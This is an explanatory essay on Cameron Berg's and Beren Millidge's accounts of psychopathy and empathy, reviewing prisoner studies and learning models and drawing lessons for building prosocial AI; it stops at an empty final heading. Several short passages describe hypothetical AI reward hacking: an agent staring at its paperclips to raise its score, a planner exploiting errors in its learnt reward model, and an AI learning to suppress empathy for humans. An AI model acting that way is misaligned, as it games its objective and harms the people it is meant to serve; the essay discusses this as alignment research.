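# What psychopathy suggests about building prosocial AI: Cameron Berg's "Computational signatures of psychopathy" and Beren Millidge's account of empathy

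## Two essays on psychopathy and the terms they use

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation, impulsiveness and persistent rule-breaking. People have these traits to different degrees, and someone who has them strongly may understand other people well but care very little about what happens to them. Most people come to care about others. What is different about how they learn, and could engineers build an AI system that learns to care in the same way?

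The question depends on learning being at least part of the explanation, which is plausible but not certain. According to *Is it good to be bad?* (2022), an evolutionary analysis of psychopathic traits, long-running studies find that the traits appear early in life and stay stable. That would fit an inborn difference, but such a difference can still affect what a child learns. A child who hardly minds being disliked will learn little from experiences that teach other children to be kinder.

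Two AI researchers have written essays on what psychopathy suggests about building prosocial AI. Cameron Berg posted "Computational signatures of psychopathy" on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety, on 19 December 2022. Berg studied cognitive science at Yale, later directed research at the company AE Studio, and now runs Reciprocal Research, which Forward Future describes as a nonprofit working on AI consciousness and welfare. He attributes much of psychopathy to taking other people's perspective only when it is useful and to learning poorly from punishment.

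Beren Millidge wrote the other essay, *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*. Conjecture, the AI safety company where he was then head of research, posted it on 4 February 2023. Millidge has a doctorate in machine learning and computational neuroscience from Edinburgh and is now chief scientist of the AI company Zyphra. His essay is about empathy in general, which he thinks is a by-product of the way brains learn to predict reward. He discusses psychopathy in one short passage, under the heading "Psychopaths etc", because people with so little empathy seem to contradict the idea that it arises by default.

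Millidge touched on the subject again in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), where he argued that genetically enhanced humans could be harder to align with human welfare than AI systems. He mentioned "smart human sociopaths" as people who can scheme and carry out complex betrayals, but did not add to his account of why they behave this way.

Neither essay reports a new experiment. Berg builds on published studies of prisoners and other offenders, and Millidge labels his own theory "pretty speculative".

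### Measuring psychopathy

Most of the research that Berg draws on uses the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R, which the psychologist Robert Hare published in 1991. A trained assessor interviews the person, reads case files and other records, and rates the person on 20 items. Each item gets 0 if it does not apply, 1 if it may apply and 2 if it applies, so the total runs from 0 to 40. Researchers most often classify a person as a psychopath at 30 or above (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021, *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*). Some use 25 to identify a high but "subclinical" level, and in Europe 25 is often the main cut-off.

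The cutoff of 30 is a convention. Sanz-García and colleagues cite several bodies of research that seem to favour treating psychopathy as a matter of degree, an extreme variant of normal personality. Pauli and Lockwood (2022), in *The computational psychiatry of antisocial behaviour and psychopathy*, describe growing agreement on this, with some dissent. They note that psychopathy is missing from the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders. The nearest diagnosis there is antisocial personality disorder, but psychopathy is more closely tied to emotional traits, such as callousness and lack of conscience.

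When researchers analyse PCL-R ratings from many people, they find that some items tend to rise and fall together. Berg works with two such clusters. The first is emotional detachment: superficial charm, manipulation, shallow feeling, absence of guilt and a belief in one's own superiority. He calls this primary psychopathy. The second, which he calls secondary psychopathy, is antisocial behaviour: serious misconduct in childhood, aggression, impulsiveness, a constant need for stimulation and disregard for rules. (Other psychologists use the same two labels for two types of person, whom they separate mainly by how anxious they are. Berg means clusters of traits, and one person can score high on both.)

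Berg grants that rival models exist but regards the two-factor result as well replicated. *The Maltreatment–Aggression Link among Prosecuted Males* describes a common alternative that divides each factor in two, so that assessors can also score four facets. The interpersonal and affective facets make up one factor, and the lifestyle and antisocial facets make up the other. Berg himself begins with a different division, by the psychologist Christopher Patrick and colleagues, into disinhibition, boldness and meanness. Boldness is contested. It includes fearlessness, and Pauli and Lockwood report that researchers still disagree about how central that trait is.

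The disagreement about what belongs in the concept seems more important than the number of factors. In the 1940s the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley defined psychopathy by personality, especially a lack of emotion behind an appearance of normality, and held that many psychopaths never commit a crime. Hare drew on Cleckley but developed the PCL-R with prisoners, and three of its items are juvenile delinquency, revocation of parole and criminal versatility. Someone who scores zero on all three can still reach 34, so a high score doesn't require a criminal record, though having one raises the score. According to Pauli and Lockwood, some researchers treat antisocial behaviour as only a symptom of the emotional traits, some treat it as the core of the disorder, at least for diagnosis, and others treat the behaviour and the traits as separable.

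This matters for Berg's argument because he offers one main learning difference for each cluster. If antisocial behaviour is largely a consequence of emotional detachment, the second cluster may not need a separate cause. If the four facets have four different causes, two learning differences are too few. The PCL-R alone cannot settle this, because a statistical cluster shows only that traits tend to occur together.

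Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, a philosopher at the University of Toronto who wrote *Psychopathy Unmasked*, goes further and challenges the foundations of the diagnosis, as he explained on a University of Chicago podcast. *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?* (Cooperman, 2026) discusses the bluntest form of his case, "There Are No Psychopaths". If Larsen is right, an experiment that compares people with high and low PCL-R scores would still have found a difference between them, but we could not infer from it a single condition with a characteristic cause. Berg needs some version of that inference.

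### How common psychopathy is

Berg puts psychopathy at roughly 1–4% of the general population and 20% of US prisoners, citing the meta-analysis by Sanz-García and colleagues for both figures. The meta-analysis, which pooled 15 studies covering 11,497 adults, broadly supports the first figure. It found a prevalence of 4.5% across all instruments but only 1.2% for the PCL-R. The lower number matches Berg's usage, since he defines psychopathy by the PCL-R. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* cites earlier estimates of 6%, 12% and even 21% for some groups, which suggests how much estimates depend on the definition and the questionnaire.

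The prison figure needs a different source, because Sanz-García and colleagues left out samples from prisons and forensic settings. *Is it good to be bad?* gives 20–30% of prison populations, with a warning that studies of prevalence are few, so Berg's 20% sits at the bottom of that range. Samples from outside the United States often come out lower:

- In *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners* (2024), a pilot study of 35 men whose scores were typical of German-speaking prisons, one man scored 30 or more and four others scored between 25 and 29.
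- According to *Associations of brain structure with psychopathy* (2025), 26% of an earlier German forensic sample reached 25, the lower cut-off.
- Of 590 people in the forensic psychiatric system of Ontario, about 7.5% reached 30, as *Adverse childhood events and self-harming behaviours among individuals in Ontario forensic system* (2024) records. The same article cites a pooled figure of 27.8% for homicide offenders.

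None of these is a new count of American prisoners, and forensic patients are a different population from prisoners. Berg's 20% is a reasonable rough figure for the United States, but probably too high for European prisons at the same cut-off. Most prisoners score well below 30, so psychopathy cannot be the usual explanation of crime.

### Three things people call empathy

Suppose a boy grabs the handle of a hot pan while his older sister watches. She can work out that he is in pain and that he had believed the handle was cool. Working out what another agent believes, wants or feels is called theory of mind, or mentalizing. She may also wince as though her own hand hurt, which Millidge, following the neuroscience literature, calls neural resonance. And she may run to fetch cold water, which requires prosocial motivation, a desire for his welfare strong enough to make her act.

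People use "empathy" to mean understanding what others feel, sharing their feelings, or caring about their welfare, but a person can have one of these without the others. A con artist may read his victim closely and wish him no good. Someone who cannot bear the sight of blood may feel a stranger's injury keenly and hurry away, while a regular donor to famine relief may feel little and give anyway. Millidge's extreme theoretical example is AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of an agent that always picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Such an agent would have an excellent theory of mind but no empathy, and would model people only to exploit them better. Millidge likens it to the classical picture of the psychopath, although he rejects that picture as a description of real people.

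He also reports that neuroscientists assign the three to separable brain circuits, but that in realistic situations they nearly always occur together. This makes experiments hard to interpret. If people with high PCL-R scores behave differently on some task, it could be because they understand less, feel less or want less for the other person, and the task may not show which.

Prosocial motivation is harder to design into an AI system than theory of mind. Millidge expects theory of mind to emerge in any sufficiently capable system that learns to predict a world with people in it, because people's behaviour is hard to predict without some idea of what they think and want. His argument doesn't imply that the system would also be motivated to help them.

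### Reward, world models and latent space

Both essays describe caring using terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. The agent acts, receives a reward or a punishment, and becomes more or less likely to act that way again. For example, a boy who burns his hand on a hot pan will be slower to grab the next one.

The pain of the burn is a primary reward, a technical term that includes punishments as negative rewards. It is built in, so nobody had to teach the boy that burns are bad. Food when he is hungry is another example. In an AI system, the engineers choose the primary reward, which might be the score in a game or a rating from a human judge.

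Meanwhile the boy learns a lot that has nothing to do with reward. He finds out that steam rises from hot things, that metal heats faster than wood, and that his father reaches for a cloth before lifting the pan. What he learns makes up a world model, a learnt model that predicts what he will observe. He needs no teacher because he can compare each prediction with what actually happens and use the difference to correct the model.

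A world model cannot store every scene in full, so it compresses each one into an internal code, which in an AI system is a long list of numbers. The space of possible codes is called the latent space. In a good latent space, similar situations have similar codes. For example, the code for a hand on a hot pan is closer to the code for a hand on a hot kettle than to the one for a hand on a cold pan.

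Primary rewards are few, but the situations the boy might meet are endless, and he cannot safely learn about each one by touch. He needs a learnt reward model, a function that takes the code of a situation and predicts how rewarding that situation will be. With it he can imagine picking up the kettle and reject the plan without getting burned again.

A toy calculation shows how this works. Let the code be a single number for heat, from 0 to 1. The boy has touched a cold pan with heat 0.1 and got a reward of 0, and he has touched a hot pan with heat 0.9 and got −10. The simplest reward model is the straight line through those two points:

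predicted reward = 1.25 − 12.5 × heat

The line predicts a reward of −8.75 for a kettle with heat 0.8, which the boy has never touched. This is a sensible warning, and he gets it without being burned. But the line also predicts a reward of +1.25 for an ice cube, with heat 0, and nothing in his experience supports that. The model has extended a pattern to a case its data did not cover, which researchers call misgeneralisation. Further experience will usually correct it, because the boy can fit a better curve once he has held some ice.

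Real codes contain far more than heat, including information about whose hand is on the pan. The sister has felt only her own burns, so her past rewards don't determine what her reward model should predict when the hand is her brother's. If the two situations are close together in her latent space, the model may predict something bad in both cases. Millidge's theory of empathy starts from that possibility.

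## Berg's account: optional perspective-taking and weak learning from punishment

The girl has to register her brother's situation before her reward model can predict anything about his burnt hand. Berg's explanation of emotional detachment concerns this earlier step. He thinks most people cannot help representing other people's points of view, whereas psychopaths can choose whether to. He attributes antisocial behaviour to a separate cause, weak learning from punishment. Each explanation depends mainly on one experiment.

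### Counting dots

Drayton and colleagues published the first experiment in 2018 as *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*. They gave the PCL-R to 106 male offenders in a high-security prison and showed each man pictures of a room with dots on its walls. In each picture, a computer-drawn person (the avatar) faced one wall. Before each picture, the man learned whose view to judge, his own or the avatar's, and saw a number. He then had to say whether that many dots were visible from that view.

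On some trials, the man and the avatar saw the same dots. On others, some dots were behind the avatar, so the man might see two and the avatar only one. Questions about his own view don't require him to consider the avatar, but most people still answer them more slowly when the avatar sees something different. This slowing is called altercentric interference. Egocentric interference is the reverse, in which a person's own view slows their report of what the avatar sees.

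Men with higher PCL-R scores showed less altercentric interference, meaning that the avatar's view distracted them less when they didn't need it. They could still take that view when the task required it, and they showed about as much egocentric interference from their own view as the other men did. The abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Psychopaths’ Disregard for Others is Not Automatic* (2018), also links the reduced altercentric interference to a higher number of assault charges.

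Berg sees this as a small-scale version of how psychopaths treat people. If representing someone else's mind is optional, a con artist can do it while choosing his lies and stop when he would otherwise have to think about the victim's ruined savings. This would also explain why psychopaths often do well on ordinary theory of mind tests, which tell people to consider someone else's thoughts and give them time to do it. *Thinking about Others' Minds*, a 2020 study of boys with conduct problems, attributes a similar idea to Drayton and colleagues, who suggested that offenders may avoid processing the emotional consequences of what they do to others, or may never attend to others' needs at all.

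Berg suspects this is "something akin to the first principal component" of primary psychopathy, meaning the single factor that accounts for more of the variation than any other. He doesn't claim that it explains all of primary psychopathy, or estimate how much it explains. The specific link to primary psychopathy is also his own inference. In her student project *Spontaneous Perspective-Taking and Psychopathic Traits*, Callie Jones describes the result as a link between faster judgements of one's own view and total psychopathy scores, which include the antisocial items.

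### Perspective or direction?

Because an avatar faces a particular direction, people may look that way, find fewer dots there and need a moment to recover, without representing what anyone sees. Jones cites a 2014 experiment in which an arrow in place of the avatar had similar effects.

Psychologists still disagree about this. Marshall, Gollwitzer and Santos (2018), in *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?*, found as much interference in non-social versions of two tasks as in social ones. They also describe contrary evidence. Nielsen and colleagues got interference from an avatar, an arrow and a two-coloured block, but the most from the avatar, and only the avatar's effect correlated with how empathetic people said they were. In another experiment, White participants took the perspective of a White avatar more often than that of a Black one. It is hard to see why the avatar's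 race would matter if it worked only as an arrow. (It also means that a prison study needs to consider the race of both the prisoners and the avatar.)

Even if people do represent the avatar's view, they may not do so automatically. The evidence in *Dissociating processes underlying level-1 visual perspective taking in adults* favours Berg, because time pressure made people worse at controlling their answers but did not affect their tracking of the avatar's view. However, *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* reports that perspective-taking was not automatic when newly sighted children, schoolchildren and adults did an easier version of the task. The effect seems to depend on details of the task, which is a problem for a theory that treats automatic perspective-taking as a basic feature of normal minds.

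If the attention explanation is right, Drayton's result could still be real, but it would mean that prisoners with high scores are good at ignoring a cue irrelevant to their goal. Berg mentions other experiments in which psychopaths paid little attention to information outside their current goal, and he treats that fixation as part of their trouble with punishment. His two findings might then have a single cause. Testing prisoners with both avatars and arrows would help to decide between the explanations. When Jones wrote, around 2020, Drayton's was the only earlier study she knew of that had used the dot task to investigate psychopathy.

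There is much more research on theory of mind in general. In *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, Song, Jones and colleagues gathered 142 effect sizes from 42 studies with 7,463 participants. But many of the tests, such as interpreting a story or working out a character's false belief, measure what people can do when asked. We learn little from them about what people do unasked, which is what Berg cares about.

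A newer result suggests that understanding people and caring about them can be even less connected than Berg supposes. *Researchers studied psychopathy and mind reading ability. One result was particularly surprising* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of 92 adults in the *Journal of Behavior Therapy and Experimental Psychiatry*. Those who reported more callousness and less empathy were better at interpreting social situations. This fits Berg's view that deliberate theory of mind is intact in psychopathy, but it isn't obvious that making such people's understanding automatic would make them care more.

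### Pressing for points

*Passive avoidance learning in individuals with psychopathy* (Blair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2004) reports the second experiment. It compared 19 psychopathic participants with 21 comparison participants, classified by the PCL-R. On each of 80 trials, participants saw one of eight numbers on a screen and either pressed the spacebar or did nothing. Pressing for four of the numbers won 2,000, 1,400, 700 or 1 points, and pressing for the other four lost the same amounts. Each number appeared ten times, and participants had to learn by trial and error which numbers not to press for.

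Pressing for a losing number is a passive avoidance error, and failing to press for a winning one is an omission error. The psychopathic group made more passive avoidance errors than the comparison group. Both groups did better on numbers with larger rewards, but only the comparison group did better on numbers with larger losses. In the psychopathic group, a loss of 2,000 points deterred pressing no more than a loss of 1 point did.

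Berg connects weak learning from punishment to how children become socialised. Human beings are at their most violent between the ages of two and three, and most toddlers gradually stop hitting because other children reject them, which hurts. A child who learns little from these small punishments will go on hitting. Adult society relies on the same kind of learning, since we jail robbers but don't reward everyone else for not robbing. Berg concludes that psychopaths who break rules probably never learned them. As with perspective-taking, he presents this weakness in learning as the largest part of the explanation for secondary psychopathy, but not all of it.

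Berg describes the difference using the neuroscientist Jeffrey Gray's theory that one brain system drives people towards rewards and another makes them hold back from threats. He thinks only the second system is weak in psychopaths.

### Slow learners and insensitive ones

Berg notes that psychopaths might do badly because losses feel less unpleasant to them, or because they learn less from losses that feel just as bad. He suspects both are true. A simple learning model shows why the difference matters.

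Let V be the value that a participant expects from pressing for a certain number, starting at 0. Every press brings a punishment of size 1, which the participant experiences as −s. After each punishment, V moves a fraction a of the remaining distance towards −s. The distance therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − a each time, and after n punishments

V = −s(1 − (1 − a)^n)

Here a is the speed of learning and s is sensitivity to punishment. The following values are hypothetical.

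| Learner | a | s | After 3 punishments | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.3 | 1 | −0.657 | −0.972 | −1.000 |
| Slow | 0.05 | 1 | −0.143 | −0.401 | −0.923 |
| Insensitive | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.131 | −0.194 | −0.200 |

After three punishments, the slow learner and the insensitive one look almost the same. By the 21st, the slow learner has reached the value that the typical learner had after three, and it will eventually catch up. The insensitive learner's value never goes below −0.2, however often it is punished. If pressing also brings excitement worth 0.3, the insensitive learner will keep pressing forever. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested in a reply to Berg that some participants may have found pressing fun. More experience is enough to correct a slow learner, but an insensitive one needs a stronger penalty.

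Blair's task gave each participant at most ten losses per number, which is little data for distinguishing the two explanations. Neither explanation fully accounts for the result. In this model, a loss of 2,000 points affects all three learners almost three times as much as a loss of 700, but the psychopathic group's errors did not fall as losses grew. Explaining that would require a further assumption, for example that large losses felt hardly worse to this group than small ones.

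Researchers can estimate speed and sensitivity separately by fitting a model to each choice. *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* did this in a study of anxiety. The best model had four parameters: separate learning speeds and sensitivities for rewards and punishments. Models of psychopathy have concentrated on speed. In one study that Pauli and Lockwood review, callous traits were associated with averaging over more past trials, which could equally mean slower learning, slower forgetting or less consistent choices.

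Passive avoidance errors may also come from a bias towards acting whatever the outcome. Someone with a strong bias of this kind would make many such errors even with normal punishment learning. *Action initiation and punishment learning differ from childhood to adolescence* found that a model including this bias best explained young people's choices. Pauli and Lockwood knew of no study that had looked for this bias in antisocial disorders.

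Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and McNally (2023), in *Reply to Jarvis and Chong*, report that people in their experiments who kept making harmful choices often had not recognised which of their actions caused the harm. The experiments were not about psychopathy, but a prisoner could fail for the same reason. Jarvis and Chong had reproduced the pattern in a model by varying one parameter, so similar behaviour can have different explanations.

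### How the punishment result has fared

Berg calls the finding "well-replicated". It has some good support, though the record is more mixed than that phrase suggests.

The best detailed evidence comes from a follow-up by the same laboratory. In *Impaired decision-making on the basis of both reward and punishment information*, Blair, Morton and colleagues (2006) tested 21 English prisoners who scored at least 30 on the PCL-R and 19 who scored 20 or less. The men chose between pairs of pictures, such as a duck and a raccoon, each of which won or lost them between 100 and 1,600 points. When both pictures lost points, the right choice was the smaller loss. The psychopathic group got these pairs wrong 22.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the comparison group. When both pictures won points, the error rates were 13.3% and 8.4%.

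Calculated from the published standard errors, the gap between the groups is about 1.2 standard deviations on punishment pairs and about 0.5 on reward pairs. Overall, membership of the psychopathic group accounted for 19% of the variation in the men's error rates. The punishment problem was large, but learning from reward was not normal either, contrary to Berg's account. A larger difference in value between the two pictures helped both groups to a similar degree, which seems hard to reconcile with the 2004 result that large losses deterred psychopaths no better than small ones. With only about 20 men in each group, neither result is precise enough to outweigh the other.

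An older experiment suggests that the problem may only appear when people are also pursuing a reward. In *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders* (1986), Newman and Kosson gave 60 White male prisoners a similar task with money at stake. Psychopaths made more passive avoidance errors when they could both win and lose, but did as well as the nonpsychopathic prisoners when their only goal was to avoid losing. A man who is just slow or insensitive should do badly in both conditions. Newman's explanation is that once psychopaths are pursuing a reward, they find it hard to shift attention to signs of punishment. The 2006 experiment counts somewhat against this, because its psychopathic group did worst on pairs that offered no reward, although those pairs were mixed in with others that did.

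Some studies didn't find the extra errors at all:

- In *Autonomic responsivity during passive avoidance in incarcerated psychopaths*, psychopathic prisoners avoided punished responses as well as others did, but their heart rates were lower after punishment. That looks more like low sensitivity than slow learning.
- Vitale, MacCoon and Newman (2011), in *Emotion facilitation and passive avoidance learning in psychopathic female offenders*, expected White women prisoners to show the deficits seen in men, and their results went against the prediction.

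The philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, who challenges the diagnosis itself, argues that most claims about psychopathy fail when researchers test them in experiments. The null results give him some support here. But several experiments found a difference, and in the 2006 study it was large, so weak punishment learning seems to be one of the better-supported claims in the field. The dot-task result is more vulnerable to his criticism because it relies heavily on a single sample.

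Berg's pairing of one learning problem with each cluster of traits is harder to defend. In the 2006 study by Blair and colleagues, errors on punishment pairs correlated with both PCL-R factors, at 0.44 for emotional detachment and 0.41 for antisocial behaviour. Adding a man's antisocial score to his detachment score did not improve predictions of these errors, which is close to the opposite of what Berg proposes. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the study deliberately compared men at the two extremes, who are likely to differ on both factors.

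Later studies suggest the same thing, however. Pauli and Lockwood describe two experiments by Oba and colleagues with Japanese undergraduates. In the first, students with stronger emotional traits of psychopathy learned less from successfully avoiding punishment. In the second, this held only for students low in antisocial traits. *A neurocognitive model of early onset persistent and desistant antisocial behavior* (2023) likewise links trouble with punishment mostly to callous and unemotional traits.

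In *Exploring when to exploit* (*Translational Psychiatry*, 2025), Atanassova and colleagues had 108 adults from the general population choose repeatedly between staying with a familiar option and trying others. The outcomes were either money or personalised rewards and painful shocks. Dolan (2025) reports in *Psychopathic traits linked to distinct cognitive disruptions in learning* that people with stronger callous traits learned less from pain. People with stronger manipulative traits responded well to pain but poorly to rewards. Those with more antisocial traits expected the rules to change much faster than they did, so past outcomes seemed a poor guide to the next one.

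Callousness and manipulation both belong to Berg's primary cluster, but in this study they were associated with nearly opposite patterns of learning. The participants were healthy volunteers, so the findings may not apply to prisoners. If the pattern holds, though, Berg has missed some learning differences and attached weak punishment learning to the wrong cluster. PsyPost's *People with psychopathic traits fail to learn from painful outcomes* suggests another explanation. It reports that people high in these traits tended to return quickly to their initial beliefs after experiencing pain. They would then be learning from the pain and losing what they had learned, rather than learning slowly or being insensitive to it.

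### Berg's advice for AI

Berg draws two lessons for developers: don't build agents that lack automatic theory of mind, and don't build agents that cannot learn from punishment.

To address optional perspective-taking, Berg wants developers to train models that predict what people value, both in general and in particular cases. He likens this to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes behaviour and infers the rewards that would explain it. The agent would use the model to predict how each action it is considering would affect others, and would take those predictions into account when choosing. Developers would also have to make this step impossible to skip. Berg's everyday example is someone who thinks a friend has said something stupid, foresees that saying so would hurt, and says something else.

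That example already assumes that the speaker minds hurting the friend. Suppose an agent scores its options like this:

score = own gain − w × predicted harm to others

If an action would gain the agent 5 units and do 8 units of harm, then with w = 1 the score is −3 and the agent refuses. With w = 0.5 the score is +1 and the agent goes ahead. With w = 0 it still calculates the harm, as required, but ignores it. With a negative w it seeks harm out. Forcing the agent to represent harm therefore does not determine w, and w is most of what we want to know about whether an agent cares.

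Berg says that the predictions must enter the decision, but not how much they should count or how an agent would come to give them that weight. His proposal would help with an agent that has a reasonable w but can avoid doing the calculation. A factory manager who never opens injury reports because they would make him feel awful might behave much better if he had to read one before every decision. The same requirement wouldn't change the behavior of a manager who doesn't care about injuries.

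The second lesson is harder to apply, as Berg acknowledges. Standard reinforcement learning puts reward and punishment on one scale. If a task has a fixed length, adding 10 to every reward can turn all the punishments into rewards without changing which behaviour is best. (If the agent can end the task early, the change matters because it makes continuing more attractive.) An ordinary agent of this kind has no separate punishment system that could fail. Engineers could create the human asymmetry by making the agent learn more slowly from bad outcomes, but they would have to choose to do so.

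Berg predicts that if later AI agents learn over long periods and pursue many goals, they will develop separate ways of approaching good things and avoiding bad ones, as he thinks brains did under evolution. He worries that developers might then neglect the avoidance side because punishment seems cruel if the system can suffer, because avoidance turns out to be harder to train, or because it is easier to specify what an agent should do than everything it shouldn't. This is reasonable to watch for, but the essay gives no evidence from AI systems that the split will occur.

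Even an agent that learns perfectly from punishment learns to avoid only what gets punished. Berg uses a speeding fine as an example of punishment that works, but a driver who learns from fines may slow down only where there are cameras. He can become very good at this without caring about the people crossing the road.

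## Millidge's account: empathy from the way rewards are learnt

Berg's proposal does not specify how much weight an agent gives to other people's welfare. Millidge suggests where some of that weight could come from. He argues that an agent whose built-in rewards are entirely selfish may still come to value other people's pleasure and dislike their pain, as a side effect of learning to predict its own rewards.

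### Why agents must learn what is rewarding

The theory builds on an earlier post, *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022), in which Millidge asked what it would take to build an agent like AIXI. AIXI needs a function that can score any possible future so that it can choose between them. Millidge calls this function a utility oracle, and he doubts that anyone could write one for a complicated goal.

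His example is an agent meant to make as many paperclips as possible. If the engineers score what the agent sees, it will do best by staring at the paperclips it already has, because looking away to make more would lower its score. If they score its internal picture of the world, they need to know in advance how a mind more capable than their own will represent paperclips. Their scoring rule will also stop working if the agent finds a better way to represent the world. Millidge concludes that a real agent will have to learn its scoring function from examples.

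Millidge thinks brains face the same problem. The cortex, which builds the world model, can represent far more situations than anyone will ever experience, so the brain needs a learnt reward model too.

### How value spills over

Millidge argues that it would be wasteful for a world model to keep "my burn" and "your burn" as unrelated concepts, because it would need at least twice the storage and twice the data to learn everything separately for itself and for others. A model that reuses its concepts will give the two burns similar codes, so the reward model will predict something bad even when someone else gets burnt. Millidge calls this "proto-empathy", though strictly speaking it is a mistake, since the other person's burn doesn't hurt the agent.

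A small illustrative calculation, not Millidge's own, shows how the mistake arises. Suppose the code for a situation has three features, each 1 or 0: someone is eating chocolate, the eater is me, and the eater is someone else. My eating chocolate is (1, 1, 0) and your eating it is (1, 0, 1). The predicted reward is a weighted sum of the features. The weights start at zero, and after each error the agent adjusts the weights of the features that were present.

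Suppose the agent has only ever learnt from its own eating, which brings a reward of 1. The first two features always occur together, so they share the credit equally, and the third weight never moves. The weights settle at

(1/2, 1/2, 0)

The agent correctly predicts a reward of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 when it eats chocolate, and predicts 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 when you do. It therefore values your eating chocolate half as much as its own, although it has no built-in interest in your pleasure.

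The more features the two situations share, the more value spills over. If they shared three features instead of one, each of the four active weights would settle at 1/4, and your eating would be worth 3/4. But the agent's experience doesn't guarantee any spillover. Even with one shared feature, the weights (0, 1, 0) fit its own meals just as well and give your eating a value of 0. The spillover depends on the learner spreading credit over all the features present, which is roughly what Millidge means when he assumes that the reward model generalises smoothly.

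The theory predicts that empathy comes in degrees and is stronger towards those more like oneself. Millidge reports that people do empathise more with their own group, and more with species more closely related to us. The theory also predicts some empathy in nearly all mammals. He cites experiments in which rats became more sensitive to pain after seeing another rat get shocks, and others in which rats would not pull a lever for food if doing so shocked another rat. These results fit his theory, but they would also fit an evolved social drive that mammals share.

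Millidge applies the same reasoning to two separate circuits. Prosocial motivation comes from the reward model, which he locates in the midbrain and the basal ganglia. Neural resonance comes from a circuit around the amygdala that learns to predict bodily reactions such as flinching. When we see someone else in pain, this circuit picks up the pain-like features in the code and makes us wince. AIXI would have neither response, however well it modelled our minds, because an agent with a utility oracle never has to estimate rewards and so has no estimates that could generalise to other people's experiences.

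Older theories also say that people map others' experiences onto their own. Millidge adds that evolution didn't have to build this ability specially, although he thinks evolution later shaped it, for example through oxytocin, a hormone involved in parental care.

### Psychopathy as a fault in the reward model

Millidge's account has to explain why some people have so little empathy if this kind of brain develops it by default. He says that psychopaths also tend to have blunted emotions, poor self-control and a taste for dangerous risks, and that they learn badly from reinforcement, especially from punishment. He attributes all of these traits, along with the lack of empathy, to abnormal reward models, which connect what the cortex represents to rewards and bodily reactions.

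The chocolate example suggests two ways this could work. If the agent's own chocolate brought a reward of only 0.2, the weights would settle at (0.1, 0.1, 0) and your eating would be worth 0.1. The agent's feelings about others would weaken in proportion to its feelings about itself. Alternatively, the agent could enjoy its own chocolate fully but put all the weight on the second feature, as in (0, 1, 0). That agent is the psychopath of fiction, who wants plenty for himself and cares nothing for anyone else. Millidge's emphasis on blunted emotion fits the first version better, though he also mentions a lack of generalisation, which fits the second.

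Blair and colleagues' 2006 prison study fits Millidge's account better than Berg's. Weak punishment learning went with both emotional detachment and antisocial behaviour, as Millidge would expect, whereas Berg needs a separate cause for each. But a single fault doesn't easily explain what Atanassova and colleagues found in volunteers, where callous traits and manipulative traits went with nearly opposite patterns of learning. It also doesn't explain why people who get little pleasure from anything, as in severe depression, don't usually become manipulative or cruel.

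Millidge says that psychopathy typically goes with an underactive or abnormal amygdala, and often with impaired connections to the midbrain's reward circuits. Recent work on the cortex is only indirectly relevant to this. In *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, Radecki, Maurer and colleagues (2026) scanned 804 prisoners in the United States, rated them on the PCL-R and asked them about their concern for others and their tendency to take other people's perspective. On the PCL-R, 178 of the men scored 30 or more and 289 scored 20 or less.

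The high scorers reported less concern than the low scorers, even after the researchers allowed for differences in perspective-taking. The reverse did not hold. Once the researchers allowed for concern, the two groups no longer differed reliably in perspective-taking. This supports the idea that psychopathy is more a failure to care than a failure to understand. It is also awkward for Berg, who ties optional perspective-taking to emotional detachment, because in this sample it was the antisocial factor that had its own link to less perspective-taking. (These are the men's descriptions of themselves, and a manipulative prisoner may not answer honestly.)

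In the brain scans, men with high PCL-R scores had a larger cortical surface area, but neither the area nor the thickness of the cortex was related to the men's empathy scores. The amygdala and the midbrain lie beneath the cortex, so the study neither confirms nor refutes Millidge's claims about them. Radecki and colleagues cite meta-analyses of brain activity that connect concern for others with reward-related regions. This fits Millidge's account, but it also fits any other account in which people find others' welfare rewarding. Radecki and colleagues also warn that earlier findings on brain structure in psychopathy have replicated poorly, partly because the samples were small.

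### What Millidge infers for AI

Millidge thinks advanced AI systems may well combine a general world model with a learnt reward model, and so might develop some empathy for humans without anyone planning it. How much empathy would depend on how similarly the system represents human situations and its own. Training on human writing could make these representations more similar, but a program that runs across a data centre and can copy itself might represent itself as something very unlike a person.

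He suggests that developers could measure this during training by presenting test situations, such as a person in distress, and checking what the reward model predicts. If the response was too weak, they could choose training data that made the model more likely to generalise to people, or edit the latent space to move humans closer.

Closeness would not be enough if the AI's own rewards had nothing to do with human welfare, a worry one reader raised in the comments on *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*. An agent can only come to value for others what it already values for itself. If engineers rewarded a system only for passing software tests, it might come to like seeing other programmers pass their tests, but it would have no reason to mind their pain.

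Millidge also points out in his 2022 post that an agent searching for plans with a high predicted reward will tend to find ones that its reward model overrates, because those look best. If the agent's concern for people is itself an error in that model, and the agent plans well, it may find something that scores higher than happy people, such as a convincing imitation of them.

Millidge acknowledges that empathy is "not a silver bullet". Most people have it, yet human history is full of war and cruelty to outsiders. He cites a brain-recording study of Israeli and Palestinian adolescents in which both groups at first responded to suffering on either side, then suppressed the response to the other side and strengthened the response to their own. He thinks people learn this suppression, which would explain why mass killings usually follow a long campaign to dehumanise the victims. An AI system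 could presumably learn to suppress empathy for humans in the same way.

### Tofu and feta

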